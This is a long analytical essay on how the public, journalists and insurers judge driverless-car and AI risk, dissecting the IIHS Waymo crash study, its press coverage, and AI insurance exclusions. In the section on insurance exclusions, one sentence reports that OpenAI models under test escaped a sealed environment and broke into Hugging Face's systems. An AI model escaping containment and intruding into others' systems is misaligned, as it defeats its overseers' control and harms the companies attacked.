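If dread and unfamiliarity raise perceived risk, a driverless car that is only as safe as a human driver should seem more dangerous. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026) reviews several experiments that support this. Liu and colleagues found in 2020 that respondents would accept driverless cars only if they were substantially safer than human drivers. In 2021, Shariff and colleagues attributed this demand partly to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on automated decisions, and partly to the greater moral outrage people feel when a machine does the harm.

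Nees (2019) offered a less emotional explanation. Most people think they drive better than average, so a car that beats the average driver may still look like a step down to them. Suppose a woman believes she crashes half as often as the average driver. A car with 30% fewer crashes than average would then seem 40% more dangerous than her own driving (0.7 against 0.5). If she is right about herself, she is right to refuse it. But this can't explain why someone who accepts Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes would still refuse to ride, because that person would have to believe they have less than a fifth of the average driver's injury crashes.

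Rafe and Das analysed a nationally representative Pew Research Center survey in which 49% of Americans said that people in their community were driving less safely than five years earlier. Those who were more worried about local driving rated AI slightly better as a driver compared with people, but they were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, which lowered their rating and left a net effect close to zero. The survey was taken at a single time, so it can't establish that worry about drivers causes worry about AI.

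People also place extra blame on automation. Peng Liu of Tianjin University and his colleagues described hypothetical crashes of partly automated cars, which a person supervises, and varied whether the automation or the driver caused the crash. As the Society for Risk Analysis reports in *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, participants assigned more blame and responsibility when the automation was at fault, wanted more compensation for the victim, and judged the crash more severe and less acceptable. This was true whether the victim was injured or killed.

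Liu's team calls the pattern an over-reaction. That seems right for judgments of severity, because the same injury is equally severe whether a person or software was driving. The extra blame is easier to defend, because a software fault, unlike one driver's lapse, may be in thousands of cars that a company chose to sell. The experiments can't show whether the extra blame is an over-reaction or a justified response, and no participant had been in a crash or had to pay for one. Real jurors hear evidence for days before they decide on damages. In an earlier field experiment by the same team, 300 people rode in a partly automated car, and their trust rose significantly while their negative feelings fell. This suggests that unfamiliarity explains part of the reaction, although a smooth ride is weak evidence about rare crashes.

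### Where AI falls on the map

Researchers often assume that people perceive the risks of AI much as they perceive those of nuclear reactors. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), a study of American adults, starts from the premise that AI is typically novel and perceived as hard to control, unlike familiar traffic hazards.

Surveys about AI fit the map only partly. If people distrusted AI mainly because it is new, their distrust should fade as they get used to it. Researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center tested this by surveying US adults and found no significant improvement in views of AI science and scientists between 2024 and 2025, while AI was becoming much more common in daily life. People saw AI scientists more negatively than scientists in general, chiefly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. A year is a short time for attitudes to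 change, but the complaint seems to be more about lack of control than novelty.

Public worries about AI don't centre on catastrophe, though dread theory might suggest they would. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative, participants worried more about immediate harms such as job losses and discrimination than about threats to humanity, even after reading dramatic warnings. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the theme least likely to mobilise them. Perhaps people find extinction frightening but unlikely, or can't connect it with their own lives. The nine scales have no item for probability, so the map can't be used to distinguish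 these explanations.

Experts worry about AI catastrophes, whereas in 1979 they thought about annual deaths and lay groups thought about disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 specialists answered the same questions over several rounds. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies carried on as they were. The comparison with 1979 is loose because the Delphi study asked about catastrophe explicitly. It also defined catastrophe broadly. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), a loss of more than $100 billion counted, as did more than a million deaths, so the 10% is not an estimate of the chance of mass death.

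### Is dread just another word for severity?

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that the dread factor may explain very little. Several of its scales measure how deadly or catastrophic people think a hazard is. That is nearly the same as rating how risky it is, so the two ratings could correlate without emotion playing any part.

*Judging dread* (Griffiths, 2015), a doctoral thesis, tested the role of emotion in dread with 1,838 people from 28 countries. It used two versions of the dread questionnaire, one in neutral language and one in emotional language. The emotional wording was associated with different answers about personal control and voluntary choice, but it did not change estimates of severity, which had a much larger influence on how people judged the consequences. Griffiths concluded that the dread factor is mainly an unemotional measure of how bad the consequences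 would be. However, emotional wording in a questionnaire is a mild way to provoke emotion, so real fear might still affect judgements of severity.

This seriously weakens the claim that the public is ruled by its feelings, but the map loses less of its practical usefulness. How bad the worst accident could be is still different information from how many people die in an average year. A regulator who knows only the yearly deaths will fail to predict which hazards the public wants to control.

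Sjöberg also objected that the early studies averaged everyone's ratings for each hazard before looking for correlations, which makes a theory look much stronger than it is for any one person. Suppose 20% of the variation in individual ratings reflects differences between hazards that everybody sees, and 80% is personal. Averaging over 95 people cuts the personal part to 80/95, or about 0.8, and leaves the shared part at 20. A theory that perfectly explains the shared part will then account for 96% of the variation in the averages, but only 20% of the variation in individual ratings.

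Slovic and colleagues checked this on their own data from 95 people by testing, for each hazard separately, whether those who rated it higher on a characteristic such as dread also thought it riskier. Most of the correlations were low. They were close to zero for voluntariness and several other scales, and averaged 0.11 for catastrophic potential. The correlations were higher for dread, reaching at least 0.20 for 13 of the 30 hazards, and for severity, reaching that level for 22. The researchers called this "modest support".

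If everyone in a sample dreads nuclear power equally, dread can't explain why they disagree about it, even if dread does affect how people judge risks. Gardner and colleagues avoided this problem in 1982 by questioning 367 people with very different views of nuclear power, including environmentalists and nuclear engineers. They found that many of the relationships seen in average ratings also held between individuals. Averages are therefore a reasonable guide to how a country will react to a new hazard, but they predict the opinion of a single customer or juror poorly.

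Newer data don't clearly support separate dread and unknown factors. For *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (2024), Hussain, Mata and Wulff collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including AI, on the nine traditional scales. One dread-like component accounted for most of the variation. The second was only slightly more important than those after it and didn't match the old unknown factor. Newness and poor knowledge were at least as closely related to the dread-like component as to the second. A model using the nine scales still predicted 81.8% of the variation in average risk ratings for risks held back from fitting. Adding data on which words people associate with each risk raised this to 91%, so the nine scales miss some information that helps predict how risky people think something is.

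### Amplified compared with what?

Calling a risk "amplified" seems to imply that it has a true size. Critics object that in practice this means the size experts give it, so the public can only be right when it agrees with the experts. Kasperson and colleagues anticipated this objection and wrote that there is "no such thing" as a true risk and a socially distorted one, because public responses help determine how large a risk is. The Three Mile Island accident, for example, did enormous economic harm that no estimate of radiation deaths would have included. In their view, amplification can correct a technical assessment that is too narrow.

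Their own paper doesn't quite keep to the view that risk has no true value. It sets out to explain why "relatively minor risks" cause alarm, and it warns that attenuation can lead people to underestimate serious ones, which is possible only if risks have true values. A more modest version avoids this difficulty by stating what concern is being compared with each time. For example, one might say that concern about driverless taxis is high compared with their injury rate on surface streets. That comparison can't show whether the concern is too high.

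The framework is also hard to prove wrong, because it can describe an outcry over a crash as amplification and a lack of notice as attenuation. Kasperson and colleagues offered it as a "fledgling" framework that might grow into a theory, and left open whether such a theory could ever predict particular public reactions. The concept of signal value does predict that accidents in poorly understood systems will alarm people more than equally deadly accidents in familiar ones, and the students' ratings support that prediction.

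### What a death count leaves out

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein didn't think the public was simply wrong. Statistics on deaths, they pointed out, omit whether people chose the risk, whether it threatens future generations, and whether the people who bear it also get the benefits. Fischhoff, Watson and Hope went further and built an index of risk for energy technologies that included such concerns:

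R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is a score for one component, such as deaths among workers, deaths among the public, illness, dread or unknown risk, and each w is the weight someone chooses to give it. Suppose two technologies both score 50 for deaths, but one scores 10 for dread and the other 90. If dread has no weight, they tie at 50. If dread has a weight of 0.2 and deaths have 0.8, they score 42 and 58. Scientists can measure the scores, but they have no special insight into what the weights should be, and the researchers called the choice of a definition "a political act".

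An index like this would also include people's mistakes, since some of the dread of nuclear power rested on beliefs about death tolls that the technical estimates contradicted. A fair test is whether people still object once they have better information. Someone who fears driverless cars because she thinks they crash more than human drivers do may change her mind when she sees the data. Someone who objects to a company testing its product on streets where she has to walk has not made a factual mistake, and a lower crash rate doesn't address her objection.

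In a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues, cited by Rafe and Das, pedestrians and cyclists viewed driverless cars more favourably than regular drivers did. People on foot have not consented to the risk from driverless cars, but they never consented to the risk from human drivers either, and they bear a large share of it. They may care most about whether the new risk is smaller and more fairly spread than the old one. Britain's draft safety principles already make that concern a rule, which officials can check using injury figures for each group of road users.

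## What journalists do with risk figures

Most people form a view of driverless cars without riding in one or reading a crash study. They rely on reporters, who have to condense a long technical paper into a few hundred words. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study of Waymo, which found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than with human drivers, is a good test case. At least a dozen outlets covered it within about two weeks of its release on 23 July 2026.

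### Which events become news

*Autonomous Vehicles* (Damjanovski, Caielli and Reitis-Münstermann, 2026), a study for the European Commission and Parliament, collected 2,921 articles published in 2024 and 2025 on popular online news sites in the 27 EU countries. Software sorted them by topic and tone, which was mostly neutral. Coverage peaked on 11 October 2024, when Elon Musk presented Tesla's Cybercab, with 53 articles against a daily average of 4.6. Company announcements also drove the peaks of June and October 2025.

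Accidents seem to have mattered more in an earlier German sample. Researchers hand-coded 359 articles published between May 2017 and October 2018 by five newspapers and news sites, and thought that accidents most probably explained the months with the most articles. Geography may account for part of the difference. Driverless taxis still operated in only a few American and Chinese cities in 2024, so European reporters had few local crashes to write about and plenty of product launches.

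A crash rate is neither a launch nor an accident. The institute's study became news mainly because somebody independent had checked a company's claim.

### One study under many headlines

Claims Journal, an insurance trade site, was enthusiastic about the IIHS result in *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Hughes (2026) was sceptical about the same result on the car site Jalopnik, in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*. Two other headlines focused on the one city where Waymo did worse than human drivers: Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) and Lewinsky's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*.

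Waymo had two crashes in Austin over 555,000 miles, or 3.60 per million miles, compared with 3.48 for human drivers. One fewer crash would have made Waymo's rate 48% lower than the human rate, and one more would have made it 55% higher. Both articles mention that the sample was small, but neither gives the number of crashes.

Confidence intervals would have shown readers how uncertain the figures were. The paper gives an interval of 60% to 75% for the overall reduction of 68%. The institute left this out of its press release, along with the paper's warning that the results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo hasn't yet started operating. In San Francisco, Waymo had 25 crashes and a rate 35% below the human one. A standard method for small counts gives an interval of roughly 4% to 58% for that reduction, which makes it much less certain than the overall figure, but most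 reports presented the two the same way.

### Lost denominators

The press release also omits the two crash rates behind the 68%, so most outlets gave only percentages. Smart Cities Dive gave both rates but wrote the human one as "4.06 crashes per VMT" (vehicle mile traveled), which would mean four crashes in every mile. A reader complained under Lewinsky's article that Waymo would of course have fewer crashes over 50 million miles than people have over 222 billion. A rate per mile accounts for that difference in mileage, but the article didn't print one.

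A missing denominator can also produce a false finding. Electrek's *Waymo is 2/3 safer than a human driver, says IIHS* pointed out that a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes happened in the dark, although Waymo's sensors don't depend on visible light. The shares were 41% and 27%. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), which linked to Electrek, listed this among the "unexpected results". But robotaxis do a lot of their driving late at night. If Waymo's cars drove 41% of their miles in the dark, a 41% share of crashes would mean that darkness made no difference to their crash rate. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage data by lighting condition and warned against reading the shares as a likelihood of crashing.

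Mistakes also spread from one report to the next. Electrek wrote that nearly half of Waymo's miles had nobody in the car. The paper counted crashed cars, not miles, and found that 31 of the 64 were empty. Waymo doesn't publish separate mileage with and without passengers. The next day, 凤凰网科技 repeated the mistake in Chinese, crediting Electrek, in *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), whose headline begins "Authoritative IIHS certification!" Carscoops and Lewinsky both wrongly attribute all 736 crashes in the federal sample to Waymo, which was involved in 488 of them.

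### Safer than whom, and where

The institute's human average, like Waymo's, includes drunk and distracted drivers, and its researchers wrote that beating it doesn't make a fleet "safe". Electrek reported this and argued that a robotaxi should have to match a person driving well. Claims Journal used the same fact to explain Waymo's success, since phones and children in the back seat don't distract its cars. When the reporter put this to Teoh, he called it "literally correct". In *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026), Streetsblog SF called for a comparison with public transport, which it considers far safer than any car.

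The type of crash matters as much as the type of driver. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo describes its cars as more than ten times safer than the average human driver, and that Waymo's research shows 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, about a seventeenfold difference. The institute's figures are 81% fewer for all injury crashes, about a fivefold difference, and 68% fewer for police-reportable crashes, about threefold. All three percentages can be correct, so "safer" tells readers little unless the reporter specifies the type of crash.

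Local outlets had a further problem because their audiences wanted to know about one city. The summary line of ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) says Waymo did better than human drivers "especially in the city of San Francisco", but the article itself correctly reports that the difference was smaller there than in Phoenix or Los Angeles.

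The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Waymo, now being tested in Philly, has a safer track record* (2026) noted that the study didn't include Philadelphia, then suggested that it could reassure hesitant Philadelphians. Perhaps it could, but they most needed the study's warning about future locations. The article also left out the results for each city, which ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to slightly more in Austin. Nobody yet knows where Philadelphia would fall.

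### Which reports kept the caveats

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* and Edelstein's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Crash Less Often Than Human Drivers* (The Drive, 2026) also covered the study. Edelstein was unusually direct about the 64 crashes, calling them "not a very big dataset". The table compares what nine reports kept.

| Report | San Francisco's 35% | The count of 64 crashes | Both crash rates per million miles | Warning that empty cars lower the injury rate | Warning that the human average includes impaired drivers |
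|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | yes | no | no | no | no |
| ABC7 San Francisco | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Streetsblog SF | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Claims Journal | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Carscoops | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Lewinsky | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Edelstein | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Electrek | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

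None of the nine reports gave the confidence interval or the warning about other places and companies. Seven included the 35% figure, and Streetsblog SF added that it might reflect inconsistent police reporting, which is a good guess given the gaps in California's records. The two that left out the figure were the only ones to mention the warning about empty cars.

The press release probably explains much of this pattern. It lists the results for all four cities and the 64 crashes, but not the two warnings. It also lists Austin as 4% worse, compared with 3% in the paper, because of rounding. All five reports in the table that give a figure for Austin use 4%. Whoever writes the release therefore decides much of what the public reads. If the institute had included its interval in the release, more stories could have reported it, though reporters might still have cut it.

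### Effects on opinion

The German researchers also scored how much technical information each article gave, such as how automated the vehicle was and how the system worked. The average score was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 42% of the articles didn't mention the degree of automation. Of all the articles, 59% mentioned at least one opportunity, while 35% mentioned at least one risk.

Most headlines were neutral and the rest tended to be negative, but the articles themselves were more positive. Headlines became more negative in the two weeks after an accident, though the association was modest (Cramér's V of 0.23, where 1 is the maximum). It was weaker for whole articles (0.15), and the balance of arguments for and against the technology didn't change.

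The tone of a headline may affect how readers respond to a technology. In an experiment published in 2018, Anania and colleagues showed people either positive or negative headlines, and those who saw positive ones were more willing to ride in a driverless car. An experiment like this can show cause, but people who tell a researcher they would ride in a driverless car may not actually do so.

The largest measured reaction followed two crashes in March 2018. On March 18, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona, and five days later a Tesla running on Autopilot was in a fatal crash. *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology* (Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the sentiment of more than 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the crashes. The negative share of tweets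 about self-driving or autonomous technology rose from 14% to 46%. Among tweets about Uber, the negative share rose from 19% to 30% and the positive share fell from 27% to 23%.

The timing leaves little doubt that the crashes caused the jump, but it can't separate the effect of the crashes from the effect of their coverage. The size of the jump is hard to interpret. People who had never tweeted about driverless cars may have joined in after the crashes, so the change in the average doesn't mean that a third of users changed their minds. Sentiment software may also count a plain statement that a car killed a woman as negative. Fifteen days is too short to tell whether attitudes recovered.

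### Effects on behaviour

Evidence that coverage changes what people do comes mainly from aviation. *Do news media kill?* (2022), from the University of Amsterdam, compared American news coverage of aviation and road accidents with data on travel and fatal accidents from 1996 to 2017. Both kinds of accident became more prominent in the news over time, out of step with real trends. When aviation accidents got more coverage, the following months had relatively more road traffic and more fatal road accidents. The proposed explanation is that frightened travellers chose to drive, which is more dangerous than flying.

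The extra road deaths came after the news coverage of plane crashes, so they can't have caused it. But a crash can reduce flying for reasons other than the news, such as airlines cancelling flights, and the period includes the September 2001 attacks, which changed air travel. The fear that is supposed to link the coverage to the deaths is also inferred from travel data. It is plausible, and worrying, that editors' decisions led to extra road deaths, but the finding doesn't prove it.

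### Effects on official decisions

Teoh and colleagues write that two infamous crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. The first was Uber's in 2018. In the second, in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both crashes were heavily covered, but a company or regulator would have had reasons to stop the cars even without the coverage. Cruise had also failed to report its crash fully to federal regulators, who later reached a consent order with the company.

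Public opinion may have had little to do with Cruise's closure. In *Navigating autonomous vehicle crashes*, Testa, Ciacci and colleagues analysed public comments on Cruise's posts on X after a serious crash. Comments were more favourable when the company's messages matched the responsibility people assigned to it at the time. But people who comment on a company's posts aren't a representative sample of the public, and the study can't show that the messages caused the favourable comments.

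In July 2026 federal officials were responding to incidents involving driverless vehicles while the crash rate looked good. According to Claims Journal's report on the institute's study, Jonathan Morrison, the head of the federal road-safety regulator, wrote to the industry that month about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency responders, and such incidents prompted the Trump administration to start work on new safety requirements. But in a statement in GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), issued the day the study came out, Jonathan Adkins, who runs the association of state highway safety offices, used the study to argue that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by overreactions to one viral video.

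Adkins has a point about single videos, but the crash rate doesn't include cases where a car blocks an ambulance, however many miles the fleet drives. The regulator also had its own record of multiple cases, so its letter wasn't simply a response to the news.

None of the studies of coverage measured official decisions. A better test would compare similar incidents that happened on busy and quiet news days. If regulators acted faster after the well-covered ones, coverage would be the most likely reason. Until someone does this, the evidence that coverage influences regulators comes from episodes such as California's November freeway ban, in which the video and the fault emerged together, making it hard to tell which one regulators were responding to.

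### What reporters add

Reporters also supply facts that official figures leave out. ABC7 San Francisco's article quotes Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, who objected that the institute had counted only crashes. His example was the traffic jam that Waymo's cars caused in San Francisco on the Fourth of July, which the station had covered. Dozens of cars blocked the streets, and one drove over lit fireworks. Banafa said that companies don't have to report such incidents, so they don't appear in the federal crash data. Streetsblog SF listed other incidents, including cars parked in bike lanes and cars passing school buses.

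The Boeing 737 MAX is a stronger example. Bloomberg counted damaged angle-of-attack sensors and showed how common the damage was. Boeing had identified this type of failure but had not analysed it.

### Probabilities of AI catastrophe

Forecasts of AI catastrophe lose even more information in headlines because they are not based on a record of miles driven. The number depends on the question and on who answered it. Suppose a survey asks ten experts for the chance of a catastrophe, and they answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90% (invented figures). The median is 5% and the mean is about 18%. A reporter could accurately write that experts put the risk at 5%, that they put it at 18%, or that one of them puts it at 90%. Readers would need the full list to see that the experts' estimates differ by a factor of 900.

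The specialists in the 2026 Delphi study assumed that companies would carry on as they were, and their definition of catastrophe included large financial losses without any deaths. Axios printed the definition, but its headline was about the five AI risks with "the highest potential for catastrophe", and many readers will picture something closer to extinction. A reporter who also leaves out the assumption about companies presents a warning about current practice as a prediction.

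When a journalist reports a single expert's probability, the useful facts are what the expert was asked, what period the question covered, and what evidence would change the answer. A single estimate has no spread to report, and readers can't check it against a track record the way they can check Waymo's crash rate against another 50 million miles.

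## How insurers price AI risk or exclude it

An insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk, so it has a stronger reason than a reporter to check how reliable an estimate is. It then sets a premium or refuses cover. Insurers have begun to price automated driving, where they have some data, but many are getting permission to exclude generative AI risks from their policies.

### From expected loss to premium

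A premium starts with the expected loss, which is probability times damage in insurance terms: the frequency of claims multiplied by their average size. The insurer adds its expenses and a charge for the risk that claims turn out much worse than expected:

premium = (claim frequency × average claim) + expenses + risk charge

An insurer has to hold enough capital to pay claims in a very bad year, and the risk charge covers the return that investors want on that capital.

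Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 plumbing firms, each with a 2% chance per year of a $500,000 claim. It has decades of records, and one plumber's flood doesn't cause another's. The insurer expects 20 claims a year, costing $10 million, or $10,000 per policy. It also wants to be able to survive a 1-in-200 bad year, which would bring 32 claims and cost $16 million, so it needs $6 million of capital beyond the expected losses. If investors want a 10% annual return on that capital, this adds $600 to the price of each policy.

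Now suppose the 1,000 customers are firms that use the same AI model to do their bookkeeping. The insurer has little data. It thinks there is a 96% chance that the model is sound, in which case 1% of the firms will claim, and a 4% chance that it has a hidden fault, in which case 26% will. The expected claim rate is still 2%. But the worst year in 200 would now produce about 276 claims and cost $138 million, so the insurer needs $128 million of extra capital.

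| Per policy | Plumbers | Firms sharing one AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Expenses | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Risk charge | $600 | $12,800 |
| Premium | $12,100 | $24,300 |

The premium doubles although the expected loss is the same. A high premium for AI cover is therefore weak evidence that insurers think AI is dangerous, since it may only mean that they don't know how dangerous it is. Insuring more customers won't solve the problem. With 10,000 plumbers, the risk charge would fall below $200 each because good and bad luck would largely cancel out, but with 10,000 firms using the same model, it would still be above $12,000 each.

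### Automated driving, where insurers have data

The insurance study that Britain's transport department cited compared Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with records from the reinsurer Swiss Re, which insures other insurers. Those records cover more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of human driving. Waymo's cars had nine property damage claims, an 88% reduction, and two bodily injury claims, a 92% reduction (Waymo, 2024). These percentages imply that human drivers would have had about 75 property damage claims and 25 bodily injury claims. Waymo's cars also did better than recent human-driven cars with driver-assistance systems.

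The injury result rests on only two claims. Counting only uncertainty due to chance, the reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from about 71% to 99%, and the reduction in property damage claims from 77% to 95%. Both injury claims were still open when Waymo published the results, so their final cost was unknown. The human benchmark came from Swiss Re, but the mileage and claims data compared with it came from Waymo.

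Liability claims are a better guide than crash counts to what Waymo will have to pay. People file them against the driver they hold responsible, so claims leave out many of the crashes in which somebody else ran into the back of a Waymo.

Expected loss depends on the size of claims as well as their frequency. If injury claims became 92% rarer but each cost five times as much, the expected cost would fall by only 60%. Claims might cost more because people demand more from a large technology company than from a private motorist. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, an American trade group, wants credible data on the frequency, size and cause of losses and on repair costs before its members price automated miles differently, according to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*.

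At least one insurer charges less when a driver-assistance system is on. In January 2026, the American online insurer Lemonade began offering Tesla owners in Arizona about 50% off the per-mile rate while the car is using Full Self-Driving, which a person has to supervise despite its name (Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use*, 2026). By October, Lemonade (2026) had extended the offer to Teslas with older computers. Lemonade uses data from the cars to tell automated miles from human-driven ones, and it expects to cut rates further as Tesla updates the software (Claims Journal's *Lemonade Launching Autonomous Vehicle Insurance*, 2026).

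The discount shows that an insurer will risk money on automated driving, but not that the system halves the risk. Drivers may switch it on mostly where driving is easy, and the insurer may accept a thin margin for a while to win customers.

Insurers also cover driverless vehicles, and in many places the law requires companies to buy this cover. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that Allianz Partners will supply Waymo's fleet and product liability insurance in London and Munich. In the United States, 38 states have rules on liability cover for autonomous vehicles, with minimums ranging from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. Tokio Marine & Nichido Fire, a Japanese insurer, planned to sell cover for AI robots from November at about 20% more than ordinary industrial insurance.

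### Why generative AI is hard to insure

Insurers often judge a new kind of risk by criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published in 1982. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, lists nine of them:

- losses happen at random
- the largest possible loss has a limit
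- the average loss is predictable
- the frequency of losses is predictable
- the insurer knows roughly as much about the risk as the customer does
- customers will pay a premium that covers the cost
- the cover is large enough to be useful
- the cover is consistent with public policy
- the law allows it

In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied the criteria for insurability to generative AI. By CSIS's account, generative AI failed three, strained five and passed one. It failed on the largest possible loss and on the gap in knowledge between insurer and customer. CSIS gives the third failure as the frequency of losses in one place and their average size in another. Insurers lack the data to estimate either.

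The problem with the largest possible loss doubled the premium in the bookkeeping example. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 80% of deployments depend on just three model providers, so a fault in one provider's model could reach thousands of policyholders at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford one mistake by an AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

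For the average loss, CSIS gives a range from 812 Canadian dollars, which Air Canada had to pay over its chatbot's false advice, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. These two losses had different causes, though CSIS attributes both to a system that confidently produces false content. The Anthropic settlement was about copying books, and another of CSIS's examples, the $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost, was a deepfake fraud. An insurer would price these separately, so the spread within each kind of claim is probably narrower, though still wide, and there are few claims to measure it with.

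The gap in knowledge between insurers and customers creates two problems: moral hazard, in which customers take less care once they have cover, and adverse selection, in which the customers with the riskiest systems are the keenest to buy. Insurers normally limit both by inspecting what they insure, but they often can't tell whether a customer uses AI at all. In a 2025 survey of 144 participants in Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, the organisers noted that most answers rested on "opinions rather than data".

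Waiting for claims to accumulate may not help insurers much. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, or grows eightfold in a year, so last year's claims involve much less capable agents. Waymo's crash rate has the same problem because its software changes, but generative AI changes faster and people use it for many more things. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use performance test results in place of some of the missing claims data.

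The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold insurance against AI underperformance since 2018. It agrees with the customer on a target error rate for a particular AI system and pays if the system does worse. Munich Re can test the system before setting a price, and the policy covers only this measurable failure rather than every loss the system might cause.

### What the exclusions remove

An ordinary business policy may pay for AI losses because it never mentions AI. Insurers call this silent coverage, and they collect no premium for it. Customers can't rely on it either. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested escaped a sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CSIS, a review that drew on about 700 corporate security chiefs then recommended that companies check how their cyber policies define "user", because a definition limited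 to employees and contractors may not cover an AI agent's actions.

After the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, Lloyd's told its underwriters to state in each policy whether it covered or excluded cyber losses. Many insurers are now doing the same for AI, mostly by excluding it.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard clauses that much of the American insurance industry uses. Since January 2026 it has offered three exclusions for generative AI (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). The broadest removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) from general liability cover. A narrower one removes only personal and advertising injury. The third removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for products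 and completed work.

Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot tells a customer that a bookcase doesn't need fixing to the wall, and the bookcase falls on her son. If the shop's policy has the broadest exclusion clause, the insurer won't pay for the boy's injuries. If it has only the narrower clause, the insurer will pay for the injuries, but wouldn't pay for a claim that the chatbot defamed a competitor.

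Some insurers have written their own exclusions. W.R. Berkley's applies to policies for directors, professional mistakes and fiduciary duties, and removes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS objects that a company could lose its cover over an accusation alone, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, has also warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers have a commercial interest in cover being available, but the objection to the wording seems right.

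In most American states, insurers need the regulator's approval for such changes. More than 60 insurance groups have filed AI exclusions, and most used ISO's clauses. The news site The Information reported in April 2026 that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from large insurers, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland (PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*).

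That 80% is a share of requests, and approval only allows an insurer to add the clause. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write ISO's clauses, didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies were still silent on AI. Two months later, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions as spreading through general and professional liability policies. Both can be true if exclusions are still uncommon but growing.

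CSIS reproduces a grid, adapted from Aon's work, that sets 14 AI risks against eight types of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, 13 have cover available, nine have limited cover and 90, or about 80%, have none. The 80% figure needs care because many of those 90 combinations would have no cover even if AI weren't involved. For example, a policy against employment claims doesn't cover patent infringement by a human either. A company needs only one suitable policy for each risk, so the number of risks that no policy covers would be more informative than the number of combinations without cover.

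### Specialist cover and its limits

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They concluded that the market is sorting AI risks by type. Munich Re concentrates on models that perform worse than promised, and the specialist Armilla on false outputs and wider liability. Other insurers offer help with copyright claims or deepfake fraud. The researchers relied mainly on insurers' public statements, so some of the cover they counted might turn out to be narrower when somebody makes a claim.

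The market for AI insurance is small. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American specialist, offers up to $50 million. Some products exclude the companies most likely to need them. An AI extension launched by the insurer AXA XL in 2024 covers firms that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use an outside service such as ChatGPT. Underwriters can inspect a model the customer controls far more easily than one that belongs to someone else.

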